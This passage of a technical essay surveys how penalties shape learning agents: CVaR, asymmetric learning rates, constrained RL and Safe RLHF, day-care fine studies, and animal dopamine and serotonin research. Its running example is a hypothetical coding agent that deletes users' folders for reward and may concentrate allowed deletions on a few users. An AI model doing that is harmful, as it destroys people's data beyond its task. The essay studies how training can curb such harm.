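The threefold rate has its largest effect when the penalty follows about 37% of deletions, lowering the value of deleting by an extra 2.7 points. When the penalty follows every deletion, a risk-sensitive agent deletes the folder exactly as often as an ordinary one.

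CVaR can even steer an agent toward a harm that it fully expects. For example, an agent might have to choose between an action that always loses four points and one that loses ten points one time in ten. The second action loses only one point on average, so an ordinary learner prefers it. An agent that considers only the worst tenth of outcomes compares −4 with −10 and chooses the certain harm.

Pessimistic Q-learning comes closest to an exception, because a penalty that the agent predicts perfectly can still lower the value of the steps before it. This happens only if the agent could avoid the penalty. If every available action leads to −10, the best and worst values are both −10, and so is any mixture of them.

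Unequal learning rates do change how quickly an agent learns and unlearns a penalty that is certain. Suppose the rate is 0.6 for bad surprises and 0.2 for good ones, and the agent has learned to value deletion at −10. Its monitor then breaks, so each unpunished deletion is a good surprise. After two of them the value is −6.4, but it would be −1.6 if both rates were 0.6. The learned penalty lasts longer but still fades toward zero if the deletions continue.

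Weighting bad surprises more heavily doesn't solve the problems that motivated a lasting penalty. A neural network that has stopped encountering a harm receives no bad surprises to weight. When a penalty cancels out in group-relative training, the advantage is zero, so tripling it has no effect.

### Evidence from people and mice

In *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (2012), Niv, Edlund and colleagues tested whether people learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. Sixteen people in a brain scanner learned by trial and error what several virtual slot machines paid. One machine always paid 20 cents, and another paid either 40 cents or nothing with equal probability. An ordinary learner would come to value both at 20 cents. A learner whose learning rate was three times as high for bad surprises as for good ones would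 value the risky machine at only 10 cents.

Most participants preferred the sure payment. For 15 of the 16, a model with two learning rates explained their choices better than one in which 40 cents felt like more or less than twice 20. The relative weight participants gave to bad surprises had a correlation of 0.90 with their preference for the sure machine, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers estimated the learning rates from the participants' choices. The scans provide a more independent check. In the nucleus accumbens, where activity followed prediction errors, the difference between the learned values of the two machines had a correlation of 0.60 with participants' preferences.

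In the same recordings, when people chose a machine with a fixed payment, the region showed no additional response when the expected money appeared. The risky machine kept producing responses in both directions. Niv and colleagues point out that unequal rates therefore distort only the values of risky options. Nobody in the experiment lost money, so a bad surprise was a missing reward, and actual penalties might work differently.

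Ordinary learning can also produce some caution, even when good and bad surprises are weighted equally. After a run of bad luck, a learner avoids the risky option and so never discovers that it undervalued that option. After a run of good luck, the learner keeps choosing the option, which corrects the overestimate. Niv and colleagues limited this effect by including trials in which only one machine was available.

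Gagne and Dayan looked for CVaR in the choices of 792 people who had played a two-stage game for rewards. Adding risk sensitivity improved the model's fit for 40% of them, after a correction for the extra parameters, and many of these appeared to give weight only to the worst fifth of possibilities or less. In a standard model, some of this caution had looked like slow learning or a habit of repeating choices. The uncertainty here was mostly about how often each option gave a reward. Experience reduces that uncertainty, so this caution should shrink as a person learns what to expect.

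The same researchers have used CVaR to study worry. *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (Gagne and Dayan, 2022) connects it to excessive avoidance and to planning between decisions. Mahajan and Seymour describe the paper's model as combining CVaR with the replay of stored experiences.

Mice differ in caution as well. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) modeled 26 mice that had encountered an unfamiliar object in a familiar arena. All of them first approached it cautiously, with their tails behind them. Twelve brave mice and five intermediate ones later approached more confidently, but nine timid mice never did.

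In the model, each mouse starts with a belief about how likely a predator is to catch it near the object, and plans with nested CVaR. In the best fits, timid mice had a lower $\alpha$ and more rigid expectations of danger. Their visits were so short that they learned little about the object's safety, and their urge to explore faded before their expectations changed. No predator ever came, so these mice were avoiding a harm they had never experienced there.

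The study can't show that the mice were using CVaR. A mouse that expects more danger behaves much like one that gives more weight to the worst outcomes, and Shen and Dayan could not tell the two apart. A model with no risk sensitivity fit the behavior equally well when it allowed each mouse its own expectations of danger, while CVaR with one set of expectations for all the mice did not.

### The cost in experience

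Caution about rare outcomes is harder to learn than an average. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for agents that maximize

$$V = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the total reward and a negative $\beta$ makes the agent cautious. For small $\beta$, this is roughly the average reward plus $\beta/2$ times its variance. At $\beta = -0.2$, the 10% risk of a ten-point penalty has a value of about −2.5, close to the result of the threefold learning rate, and a certain penalty is again worth exactly −10.

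The proof concerns regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy while it learns, judged by the same risk-sensitive measure. For ordinary learners, regret need only grow as a power of the number of steps in a task. Fei and colleagues show that for risk-sensitive learners in the hardest tasks, it must grow exponentially with both the number of steps and the size of $\beta$. This holds for both risk-seeking and cautious agents, and for every algorithm whose regret grows no faster than about the square root of its total experience.

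Rare outcomes can dominate the exponential average, and an agent seldom sees them. CVaR has a similar practical difficulty, since 1,000 jobs contain only ten examples of the worst 1%. The guarantees for the two algorithms that Fei and colleagues propose include the factor

$$\frac{e^{3u}-1}{u}, \qquad u = |\beta|H^2$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. At $\beta = -0.01$, going from 10 steps to 20 makes this factor about 2,100 times larger. It is an upper limit on regret, and real tasks may be far easier. But if the agent has to learn from real harm, a designer who wants a more cautious agent at the end of training may have to accept more harm along the way.

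## Raising the penalty until harm falls below a limit: constrained learning

A designer who wants an agent to delete fewer files can raise a fixed penalty but has to guess how high to set it. In constrained learning, the designer sets a limit on harm instead, and a program keeps adjusting the penalty according to how much harm the agent still does. The program makes the same adjustment whether or not the agent expects the penalty.

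### Setting the limit

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, for which the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. The agent receives two separate signals, a reward and a cost, where the cost measures harm. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

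Here $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that the policy $\pi$ earns on average, $J_C(\pi)$ is its average total cost, and $d$ is the cost budget. For the coding agent, the cost could be 1 for each job in which it deletes a user's folder and 0 for every other job. A budget of 0.1 then allows deletions in 10% of jobs. (A real designer would choose a much lower figure, but this one keeps the arithmetic readable.)

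The standard solution combines reward and cost in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for one unit of cost, in this case one deletion. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy under the current penalty, and the program then updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

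The step size $K$ sets how strongly the penalty responds. The agent's prediction error does not appear in this rule.

### A short run in numbers

As before, deleting the folder earns four points, working around it earns one, and the agent chooses by softmax at a temperature of 1. The penalty starts at zero and $K$ is 2. In each round, the agent practices until it predicts the current penalty exactly. The program then counts deletions and adjusts the penalty.

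| Round | Penalty per deletion | Jobs with a deletion | Change in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | +1.71 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 78% | +1.37 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 48% | +0.76 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 30% | +0.40 |
| 5 | 4.24 | 22% | +0.25 |
| 10 | 4.93 | 13% | +0.05 |
| In the limit | 5.20 | 10% | 0 |

The agent's prediction error is zero at every adjustment, yet the penalty keeps rising because deletions are still above the limit. Once they fall to 10%, the penalty stays at 5.2 points. A fixed penalty of 5.2 would have had the same final effect, so the multiplier is useful for finding that number and changing it when circumstances change.

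Raising the penalty this way answers the objection that a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. If deleting the folder started earning eight points, deletions would exceed the budget again and the penalty would rise to 9.2.

The penalty can also disappear. Suppose a new tool makes the workaround worth seven points while deletion still earns four. Deletions drop to almost none, and the program lowers the penalty by up to 0.2 points a round until it reaches zero after 29 rounds. The agent then deletes a folder in about 5% of jobs without any penalty, which is within the budget.

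In this run the penalty can rise by as much as 1.8 points in a round but can fall by only 0.2, because harm can't go below zero and so can't be under the budget by more than the budget itself. A tighter budget makes the penalty fall even more slowly. With a budget of zero, the penalty never falls. If the agent always keeps some small chance of deleting, the penalty then grows without limit, as it does in a learner that never subtracts the predicted penalty.

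Lowering the penalty slowly may help an agent that forgets, since the penalty could still be high when the agent starts deleting again. But the multiplier is a number in the training program and doesn't preserve the agent's own predictions. An agent that has forgotten the penalty for deletion will do some harm before the program can respond.

The agent still has to learn about harm, and it does so from prediction errors. Stooke and colleagues train one estimate of future reward and another of future cost. The second learns from the error

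$$\delta_C = c + \gamma V_C(s') - V_C(s)$$

where $c$ is the cost just received and $V_C$ is the total cost the agent predicts from a situation. When the agent knows exactly what deletion costs, this error is zero. The multiplier then sets how much the prediction counts. If it rises from four to six, the overall value of deleting falls from zero to minus two immediately, without another deletion and without any surprise about harm. An agent that stores only one combined value would first have to experience the larger penalty. Stooke and colleagues keep the estimates apart because the multiplier can change quickly.

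### Overshoot and oscillation

The run in the table is smooth because the agent adapts fully between adjustments. In practice, the policy and the multiplier usually change together, a little at a time. The multiplier rises while harm is above the limit, so it is highest when harm comes down to the limit. The penalty is then stronger than needed and pushes harm well below the limit. The multiplier then falls until harm climbs back to the limit, by which time the penalty is too weak to hold it there.

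Stooke and colleagues saw such swings throughout the training of a simulated four-legged robot. Proofs that the method reaches a good policy assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. They point out that the agent may therefore exceed its budget many times before the penalty takes full effect.

Their correction comes from control engineering, where a rule that adds up past errors is called integral control. They add two terms:

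$$\lambda = \max(0,\ K_P\Delta + K_I I + K_D D)$$

$\Delta$ is the amount by which harm currently exceeds the budget, and $I$ is the running total of that excess. $D$ is the increase in harm since the last measurement, or zero if harm has fallen. Suppose the budget is 10%, deletions have just risen from 20% to 30% of jobs, and the running total is 0.7. With $K_P = 5$, $K_I = 2$ and $K_D = 5$, the penalty is 1.0 + 1.4 + 0.5, or 2.9 points. If deletions return to 10% in the next round, the first and last terms become zero and the penalty drops by about half, to 1.4.

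The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move toward goals among hazards. With the ordinary rule, harm oscillated or overshot the limit in most tasks. The first new term damped the swings while the robots still earned high rewards. A much larger step size in the ordinary rule also removed the swings, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less. The last term prevented overshoot and made harm rise more slowly toward the limit.

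### Limits in language and robot training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models. Crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. One network learned to predict the helpfulness judgments. Another, the cost model, learned to predict harm, giving positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones. Training then rewarded helpfulness while a multiplier adjusted the weight on harm.

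After three rounds, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model even then, had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the answers more helpful. The multiplier doesn't account for all of this improvement, because each round also added new human judgments, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is more direct evidence of the multiplier's effect. As judged by GPT-4, very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier.

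Later work has focused on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms converge on the best policy within the limit. They learn from human preferences without a separate reward model, and the proof covers interactions with no fixed end. Convergence doesn't rule out violations during training.

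*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a limit to robot arms that follow everyday-language instructions using camera images. The robot practices inside a video model that predicts the result of each movement, so mistakes in training cause no physical damage. One network scores progress on the task, and another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step. An attempt's risk score is the average estimate over its 16 riskiest steps, with a limit of 0.2. The method normalizes rewards and risk scores separately, as Constrained GRPO does.

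The main measure was the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task without a collision. The results below are from simulation, with obstacles placed as in training.

| Method | Practices in a video model | Limits harm | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO | Yes | No | 44.88% |
| SafeVLA | No | Yes | 45.00% |
| SafeDojo | Yes | Yes | 53.25% |

This suggests that the limit and the simulated practice work better together than either does alone, although the three systems also differ in other ways. With obstacles in new positions, *SafeDojo* and SafeVLA effectively tied, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On a real robot, *SafeDojo* achieved 70% over five tasks, the best result of the methods tested, but the number of trials was modest.

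The evidence for the multiplier itself is weaker. On a single simulated task, safe successes fell only from 48% to 46% when the researchers stopped adjusting it. Its starting value mattered far more, with safe successes at 38% for a start of 0.1, 58% for 0.2 and 26% for 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. At the end of the selected run, the predicted cost was 0.101, and at that level each update lowers the multiplier by 0.005. So the designers still had to find a good penalty by hand, although the multiplier is supposed to find one automatically.

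### What an average limit permits

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be harmless. They replaced this goal with a limit on average harm because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer.

A limit on average harm doesn't control who suffers it. If the coding agent deletes folders in 100 of 1,000 jobs, it meets a limit of 10% even if all 100 jobs belong to the same few users. Training may concentrate the damage, because the agent earns the most reward by using its permitted deletions where they save the most time. And if the limit measures harm by the number of files lost, losing 1,000 files in one job counts the same as losing one file in each of 1,000 jobs.

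If harm scores can be negative, several answers that are safer than they need to be can also offset a very harmful one. In Dai and colleagues' system, nine answers that score −1 and one that scores +9 average out to zero. A yes-or-no score avoids this because a harmless answer can't offset a harmful one.

The limit also applies only to harm as the program measures it. The cost models in Safe RLHF classified about 85% of test answers correctly in the last two rounds. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that staying within the budget on predicted collisions does not show that a real robot would stay within the intended limit.

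A designer can narrow these gaps by setting a separate limit for each group of users, or by limiting the average of the worst outcomes (CVaR). Mahajan and Seymour suggest that some harms can be traded against reward, while others, such as severe tissue damage, are better given absolute limits. However, their review also cites theoretical work showing that stricter limits slow reward learning.

### Prices and limits

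With a fixed penalty, the amount of harm can vary, whereas constrained learning sets a limit on harm and adjusts the penalty to meet it. The best-known example of what can go wrong with a fixed penalty comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late.

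For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centers then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child (about $2.70) for parents who were more than ten minutes late. They added it to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17 they dropped the fine without explanation. The other four centers never had one. The published counts give these averages for late arrivals per center per week:

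| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness dipped to 6.5 in the first week of the fine, then climbed for several weeks and settled at about twice its original level. It didn't come down when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't decide between them. Parents may have worried that repeated lateness would have a serious consequence, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they would face, and they still knew this after it was removed. Or parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favor they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

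The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks that the economics website Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to speak to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) responded with *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, a follow-up in ten centers whose managers agreed to take his calls. Lateness rose under the fine again, and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had been late most often beforehand. When other researchers described the same situation in an online survey, however, the fine reduced the lateness that people expected of themselves, and the effect ended with the fine. The survey measured what people expected to do rather than what they did, but its result is a reason not to treat the original effect as a general law.

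The parents knew the size of the fine and could be sure that the teachers would notice their lateness, so after a few weeks the fine can hardly have surprised them. The case shows that harm can continue at a steady, high rate even when people fully expect a fixed penalty. It doesn't show that the fine failed because parents expected it. The fine was small, and Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) accept that a large enough one would have worked. The fine for running a red light in Israel at the time was 1,000 shekels, and *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up.

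An ordinary learner also would not reproduce the rise above the original level, because adding a small penalty to deletion can only lower the value the coding agent assigns to it. For the parents, the fine apparently removed some other restraint, such as guilt or fear of a worse sanction.

Migotti (2015), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that penalties are not prices, and rejects the view that they are equivalent in practice because both attach costs to actions. A simple learning agent, however, receives only the deduction, so a ten-point penalty and a ten-point price affect it in the same way. Under a limit, a penalty differs from a fixed price because it keeps rising while harm stays above the limit. If the centers had set a limit of eight late arrivals a week and raised the fine by one shekel for each arrival above it, 16 late arrivals a week would have taken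 the fine from 10 shekels to 18 after one week and 26 after two.

No day-care center seems to have tried such a rule, but one French town used a steeper penalty. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied late pickups at the 32 municipal after-school centers of Asnières-sur-Seine. From January 2013 the town charged a fine that rose with the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had also involved parents in designing the scheme and stressed the burden on staff, so we can't credit the drop to the fine alone.

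## Do brains keep aversive signals that prediction does not cancel?

Recordings from animals' brains give more direct evidence of what an expected punishment does inside a learner than a count of late parents does. The count shows only that parents kept arriving late when they knew exactly what it cost. If some brain cells respond at full strength to every punishment, however well the animal predicts it, then at least one kind of successful learner already has something like a lasting penalty.

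In the standard experiment, researchers pair a cue, such as a tone, with a punishment until the animal learns the connection. They then deliver the same punishment, sometimes after the cue and sometimes without warning, and compare the responses. They may also track the response during training, or give the cue without the punishment. The table shows how two possible signals would behave if the punishment were worth minus ten and the animal predicted it perfectly.

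| Event | Signal for the punishment itself | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment without warning | −10 | −10 |
| Cue | 0 | −10 |
| Punishment after the cue | −10 | 0 |
| No punishment after the cue | 0 | +10 |

(Some cells become more active when something bad happens, and for them the signs are reversed.)

A lasting penalty must keep changing the animal's predictions or choices after the animal has come to expect it. Finding a signal for the punishment itself would not settle the dispute, because ordinary learners also have one, the penalty $r$.

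Comparing responses to cued and uncued punishments can also mislead. A response may shrink over training through habituation, even if the animal predicts nothing, so both kinds of punishment should come in the same session. An animal that knows a puff of air is coming can shut its eye, so the cued puff stimulates the eye less. And if the animal never learned what the cue means, its response to the cued punishment will stay high because the punishment still surprises it.

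### Dopamine responses that prediction reduces

A few small groups of cells in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, across much of the brain. Many of these cells fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. They respond less to the reward once a cue predicts it, and they pause if it fails to arrive. This is the classic evidence that brains learn from prediction errors. Researchers have long disagreed about whether punishments produce the same pattern in reverse.

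In monkey recordings that Christopher Fiorillo published in 2013, dopamine cells responded to an unpleasant air puff much as they did to a neutral event, whether or not the monkey expected it. Fiorillo concluded that these cells do not signal unpleasantness and that some other chemical must do so.

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* (2016), Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues reported a different result in mice. Many earlier researchers had identified dopamine cells by the shape of their electrical signals, a method that can be unreliable. Matsumoto and colleagues instead gave the cells a light-sensitive protein that made them fire when exposed to light, and used this response to identify them.

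In sessions with few rewards, one odor preceded an air puff on 75% or 90% of its trials. Air puffs reduced firing in most of the 38 dopamine cells tested, but by less when the odor had predicted them (p = 0.02). When the odor came without the puff, firing rose slightly. Blinking can't explain that rise, though it might explain the weaker response to predicted puffs, since the mice learned to close their eyes in anticipation. Some response to a predicted puff should remain even when the prediction is exact, because if a puff follows the odor only 75% of the time, the prediction accounts for three quarters of the puff and leaves a quarter as error.

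The same cells seemed to combine good and bad outcomes on one scale. Matsumoto and colleagues used another odor that led to water on 25% of trials and to an air puff on the rest. Across 26 cells, the average response to this odor fell between the responses to an odor that predicted only water and one that predicted only the puff. A reward can offset a punishment in such a signal, as it does in an artificial agent with a single value.

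The number of rewards in a session also affected the response. The odor that predicted a puff reduced firing in all 12 cells recorded when 13% of trials gave water, but in only 11 of 17 when 36% did. In the sessions with more rewards, the cells fired a brief burst after almost any event, which hid the reduction that followed. The same may have happened in Fiorillo's monkeys, although he also recorded mostly from a different part of the midbrain.

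Dopamine cells whose fibers run to the tail of the striatum provide a clearer case of a teaching signal that fades. The striatum helps an animal select actions, and its tail receives much of its input from the areas for hearing and vision. In *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) measured activity in these fibers while 13 male mice heard a tone five times, each time with a mild shock to the feet. Activity rose strongly at the first shock and less at the fifth (p = 0.013), while the response to the tone grew. Dopamine levels, measured directly at ten sites in eight other mice, changed in the same way.

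Habituation could also weaken the response over five shocks. To rule it out, Zafiri and colleagues gave well-trained mice some shocks after the tone and others without it. At nine recording sites, the shocks without the tone produced a stronger response (p = 0.0078).

They also tested whether the mice needed this signal to learn. Ten mice that had lost these dopamine cells froze less at the tone than 12 control mice, both during training and a day later. Briefly silencing the fibers weakened learning, and stimulating them strengthened it. But once a mouse had learned to fear the tone, it no longer needed the cells to show that fear. The teaching signal shrinks as the animal learns while the fear remains, as opponents of an exemption would predict.

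Both experiments' results are compatible with some response to a predicted punishment remaining. As the algebra for partial exemptions showed, incomplete subtraction only has the effect of a larger ordinary punishment, so any remaining response would not act as a small lasting penalty.

### Responses that persist after training

Some cells that release serotonin, another chemical messenger, look like better candidates. In *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility*, Matias, Lottem and colleagues (2017) recorded the combined activity of serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe, the main source of serotonin for the forebrain. The mice learned which of four odors led to a large drink of water, a small one, nothing, or a mild air puff to the eye.

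After about two weeks of training, the cells responded little or not at all to the large drink when its odor had predicted it, but they still responded to the air puff. The researchers then switched the odors, so that the puff followed the odor that used to predict the large drink. The puff was now unexpected, but the response to it did not change significantly in eight mice. In a further test with four mice, the response did not clearly depend on whether an odor came before the puff.

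Matias and colleagues warn that the mice may never have learned to predict the puff. The animals blinked when it hit them but did not learn to blink beforehand. Two seconds passed between the end of the odor and the puff, compared with one second in the experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, whose mice did learn. If Matias's mice didn't predict the puff, it surprised them every time, and an ordinary prediction error would also have persisted. But the mice had learned which odors led to water over the same two seconds. Matias and colleagues can't explain why the mice would have failed only with the puff, so they leave open the possibility that serotonin cells have a separate response to unpleasant events.

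Such a response might still not teach the animal to avoid anything. Matias and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which activating serotonin cells did not seem to drive learning about bad outcomes the way dopamine drives learning about good ones. In a separate test with eight mice, they silenced serotonin cells, and the animals took longer to stop licking after an odor that no longer led to water, but no longer than usual to learn that a previously worthless odor now did. This suggests that the cells help an animal abandon an old habit, which is different from maintaining its fear of a familiar punishment.

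Loud white noise avoids some of the problems with air puffs, because an animal can't shut it out. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value*, Goedhoop, van den Boom and colleagues played it to rats while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core. Dopamine there usually follows the prediction-error pattern closely when the outcome is a reward.

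Six seconds of noise lowered dopamine in 16 rats from the first trial. By the fifth pairing, a tone played before the noise also lowered dopamine, so the rats had learned the connection. Yet the drop during the noise did not shrink over 30 pairings, and in six rats followed for longer it was about the same on days 1, 5 and 9. In 11 rats, the noise lowered dopamine equally with and without the tone. Prediction affected only the recovery, which was slower after noise that came without warning.

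In ten rats that learned to expect a food pellet, the dopamine response had moved almost completely from the pellet to its cue by the sixth day. But in the four rats that heard the noise over the same period, most of the shift happened on the first day, and it then stopped partway to the cue.

The drop in dopamine during the noise therefore passes the basic test for a signal that prediction doesn't cancel, but it is a poor measure of how bad the punishment is. Rats avoided loud noise more than quiet noise, yet in six rats dopamine fell by about the same amount whether the noise was 70 or 96 decibels. Duration mattered more, and dopamine was still falling at the end of 24 seconds of noise. A penalty copied from this signal would depend on how long a harm lasted but not on how severe it was.

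There is also reason to doubt that the drop keeps training the rats' prediction. If every burst of noise had made the prediction more negative by the same amount, the response to the tone should have kept growing, as the predicted penalty does in an artificial learner that never subtracts its prediction from the penalty it receives. Instead, the response was stable between days 5 and 9. Forgetting might have offset the effect of each burst. For example, an estimate that gains five points with each punishment and then loses a tenth of its size before the next one levels off at 50. The prediction would then depend on how often the noise came, which Goedhoop and colleagues didn't test. A simpler explanation is that the drop during the noise does not train the prediction in this way.

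Even neighboring parts of the same brain region can behave differently. In a 2025 study, Gabriela Lopez, Talia Lerner and colleagues at Northwestern University recorded dopamine in two parts of the nucleus accumbens as mice learned to avoid a foot shock. A mouse could avoid the shock by crossing to the other side of its box during a five-second warning. Neuroscience News' *Your Brain Learns From Fear, Thanks to Dopamine* describes the results.

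In the ventromedial shell, dopamine first rose when the shock came. The rise then moved to the warning and faded once the mice were skilled at escaping. In the core, dopamine fell in response to both the shock and the warning, and the fall at the warning grew as the mice improved. When the researchers made the shock unavoidable, both signals returned to their patterns from earlier in training.

The actor-critic account of avoidance, in which a warning loses its negative value once the animal reliably escapes, fits the shell better than the core. The growing response in the core suggests that some part of the brain continues to assign the warning a negative value. But that value is a lasting prediction of punishment, which every learner that avoids harm needs in some form. Skilled mice received few shocks, so their recordings provide little evidence of how the core responds to a punishment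 that an animal expects and receives.

The signal in the shell may not be specific to punishment. The review *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* points out that dopamine in the ventral part of the accumbens also rises in response to rewards, so it probably marks events as important, whether good or bad.

### A separate system for threats

Supporters of separate values for reward and punishment, such as MaxPain's designers, cite evidence that brains separate them too. The most detailed such proposal concerns the tail of the striatum. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas, Akiti and colleagues, 2018) reports that dopamine activity there increased with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus but didn't reflect the value of rewards. It proposes that dopamine supports at least two kinds of learning,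 one about value and the other about external threats. *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling* (Siciliano, Mills and Tye, 2018), a commentary published alongside the study, describes the same two-part model.

Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019), in *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, describe experiments in which mice chose between a left and a right port to get water. When the researchers stimulated dopamine fibers in the ventral striatum as a mouse drank at one port, the mouse came to prefer that port. When they stimulated dopamine fibers in the tail of the striatum instead, the mouse came to avoid the port, even though it still got water there.

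They then destroyed the dopamine cells that supply the tail and made one port worse than the other. Normal mice avoid a port that delivers an air puff, a bitter taste or less water. The injured mice no longer avoided the air puff, but they still learned to avoid the bitter taste and the smaller drink. So the threat system doesn't handle every bad outcome. MaxPain, by comparison, sends every negative number to its punishment learner. If the two-part model is right, a ten-point deduction for deleting a file might be more like a smaller drink than an air puff.

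A normal mouse approaches an unfamiliar object and quickly retreats, and it may keep doing this for more than ten minutes. The injured mice were equally cautious at first but soon stayed near the object for much longer. This suggests that dopamine in the tail of the striatum maintains caution by reinforcing each retreat.

However, the threat signal isn't necessarily permanent. Zafiri and colleagues saw responses to shocks shrink with prediction in the same part of the striatum. MaxPain also keeps penalties separate, but learns them by prediction error.

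In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) tracked the signal while mice weighed a threat against a reward. Thirsty mice could leave a shelter to look for water. An object that the researchers called a monster stood at the far end of the arena. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to the shelter, but it never hurt any of the mice.

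All 24 mice crossed the line the first time, and most then fled without reaching the water. Over the rest of the first day, they increasingly turned back before the monster moved. In later sessions they got the water more and more often. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, measured in 19 mice, rose when the monster charged. Mice with larger rises avoided the monster more (correlation 0.69).

Dopamine also helped cause the avoidance. Six mice without the relevant dopamine cells avoided the monster less than six normal mice did. A drug that raised dopamine in the tail of the striatum made mice avoid even a small monster that untreated mice mostly ignored.

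The rise in dopamine at each charge shrank from session to session. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that the mice may have learned to predict the charge, learned that it was harmless, or both. These explanations have different implications for an exemption. If the monster was harmless, the mice were right to lower their estimate of the danger, and a signal that did not fade would have made them miss out on water needlessly. Testing whether the signal also fades for a threat that remains dangerous would require a monster that occasionally hurts the mice.

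Even after the mice had learned to reach the water, they hurried back to the shelter faster than they did when there was no monster, so they had not simply forgotten the threat. Overcoming the threat also depended on D2 neurons in the tail of the striatum. Twelve mice that lost these neurons avoided the monster about as much as normal mice on the first day, but didn't improve over the next two. So at least part of the normal improvement came from a separate process that let the mice act in spite of the threat. An artificial agent could be built the same way, with a stable estimate of harm and a separate rule for when to accept the risk.

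The threat signal's most unusual feature is that it seems not to respond when an expected punishment doesn't come. An ordinary prediction error would reverse direction and weaken the fear. Zafiri and colleagues omitted the shock on a random half of trials and found no significant response in the tail of the striatum. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida report the same for omitted air puffs, and argue that it makes sense not to erase the memory of a danger too quickly.

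In mathematical terms, such a learner raises its estimate after a bad surprise and ignores good ones:

$$P \leftarrow P + \eta\,\max(c - P,\ 0)$$

Here $P$ is the predicted punishment and $c$ the actual one, both counted as positive numbers. If a ten-point punishment follows a tone half the time, an ordinary learner comes to predict five points. The learner described above raises its estimate toward ten and keeps it there, even if the punishments stop. It is an extreme case of learning from good and bad surprises at different rates, because it learns nothing from good ones.

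This learner's errors still shrink as its estimate rises, so the signal is an ordinary one and only the memory lasts. The estimate also can't exceed the worst punishment the learner has received. But a single ten-point false alarm could raise the estimate for a harmless action by five points, and the rule would never lower it.

Brains can reduce learned fear. Zafiri and colleagues cite several studies in which other dopamine cells became active when an expected punishment did not arrive, which helps animals learn that the danger has passed. In the white-noise experiment, the tone stopped lowering dopamine within 20 trials once the noise no longer followed it. So although the threat system is slow to drop a prediction, other systems also affect whether the animal remains afraid.

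### Behavior under repeated punishment

Brain signals matter here only insofar as they affect behavior. The best-known evidence on how behavior changes under steady punishment comes from an experiment that the psychologist Nathan Azrin published in 1960. Pigeons pecked a key for occasional food and received a shock after each peck. Mild shocks sharply reduced the pecking at first, but it recovered as the punishment continued. Under severe shocks, it recovered little or not at all.

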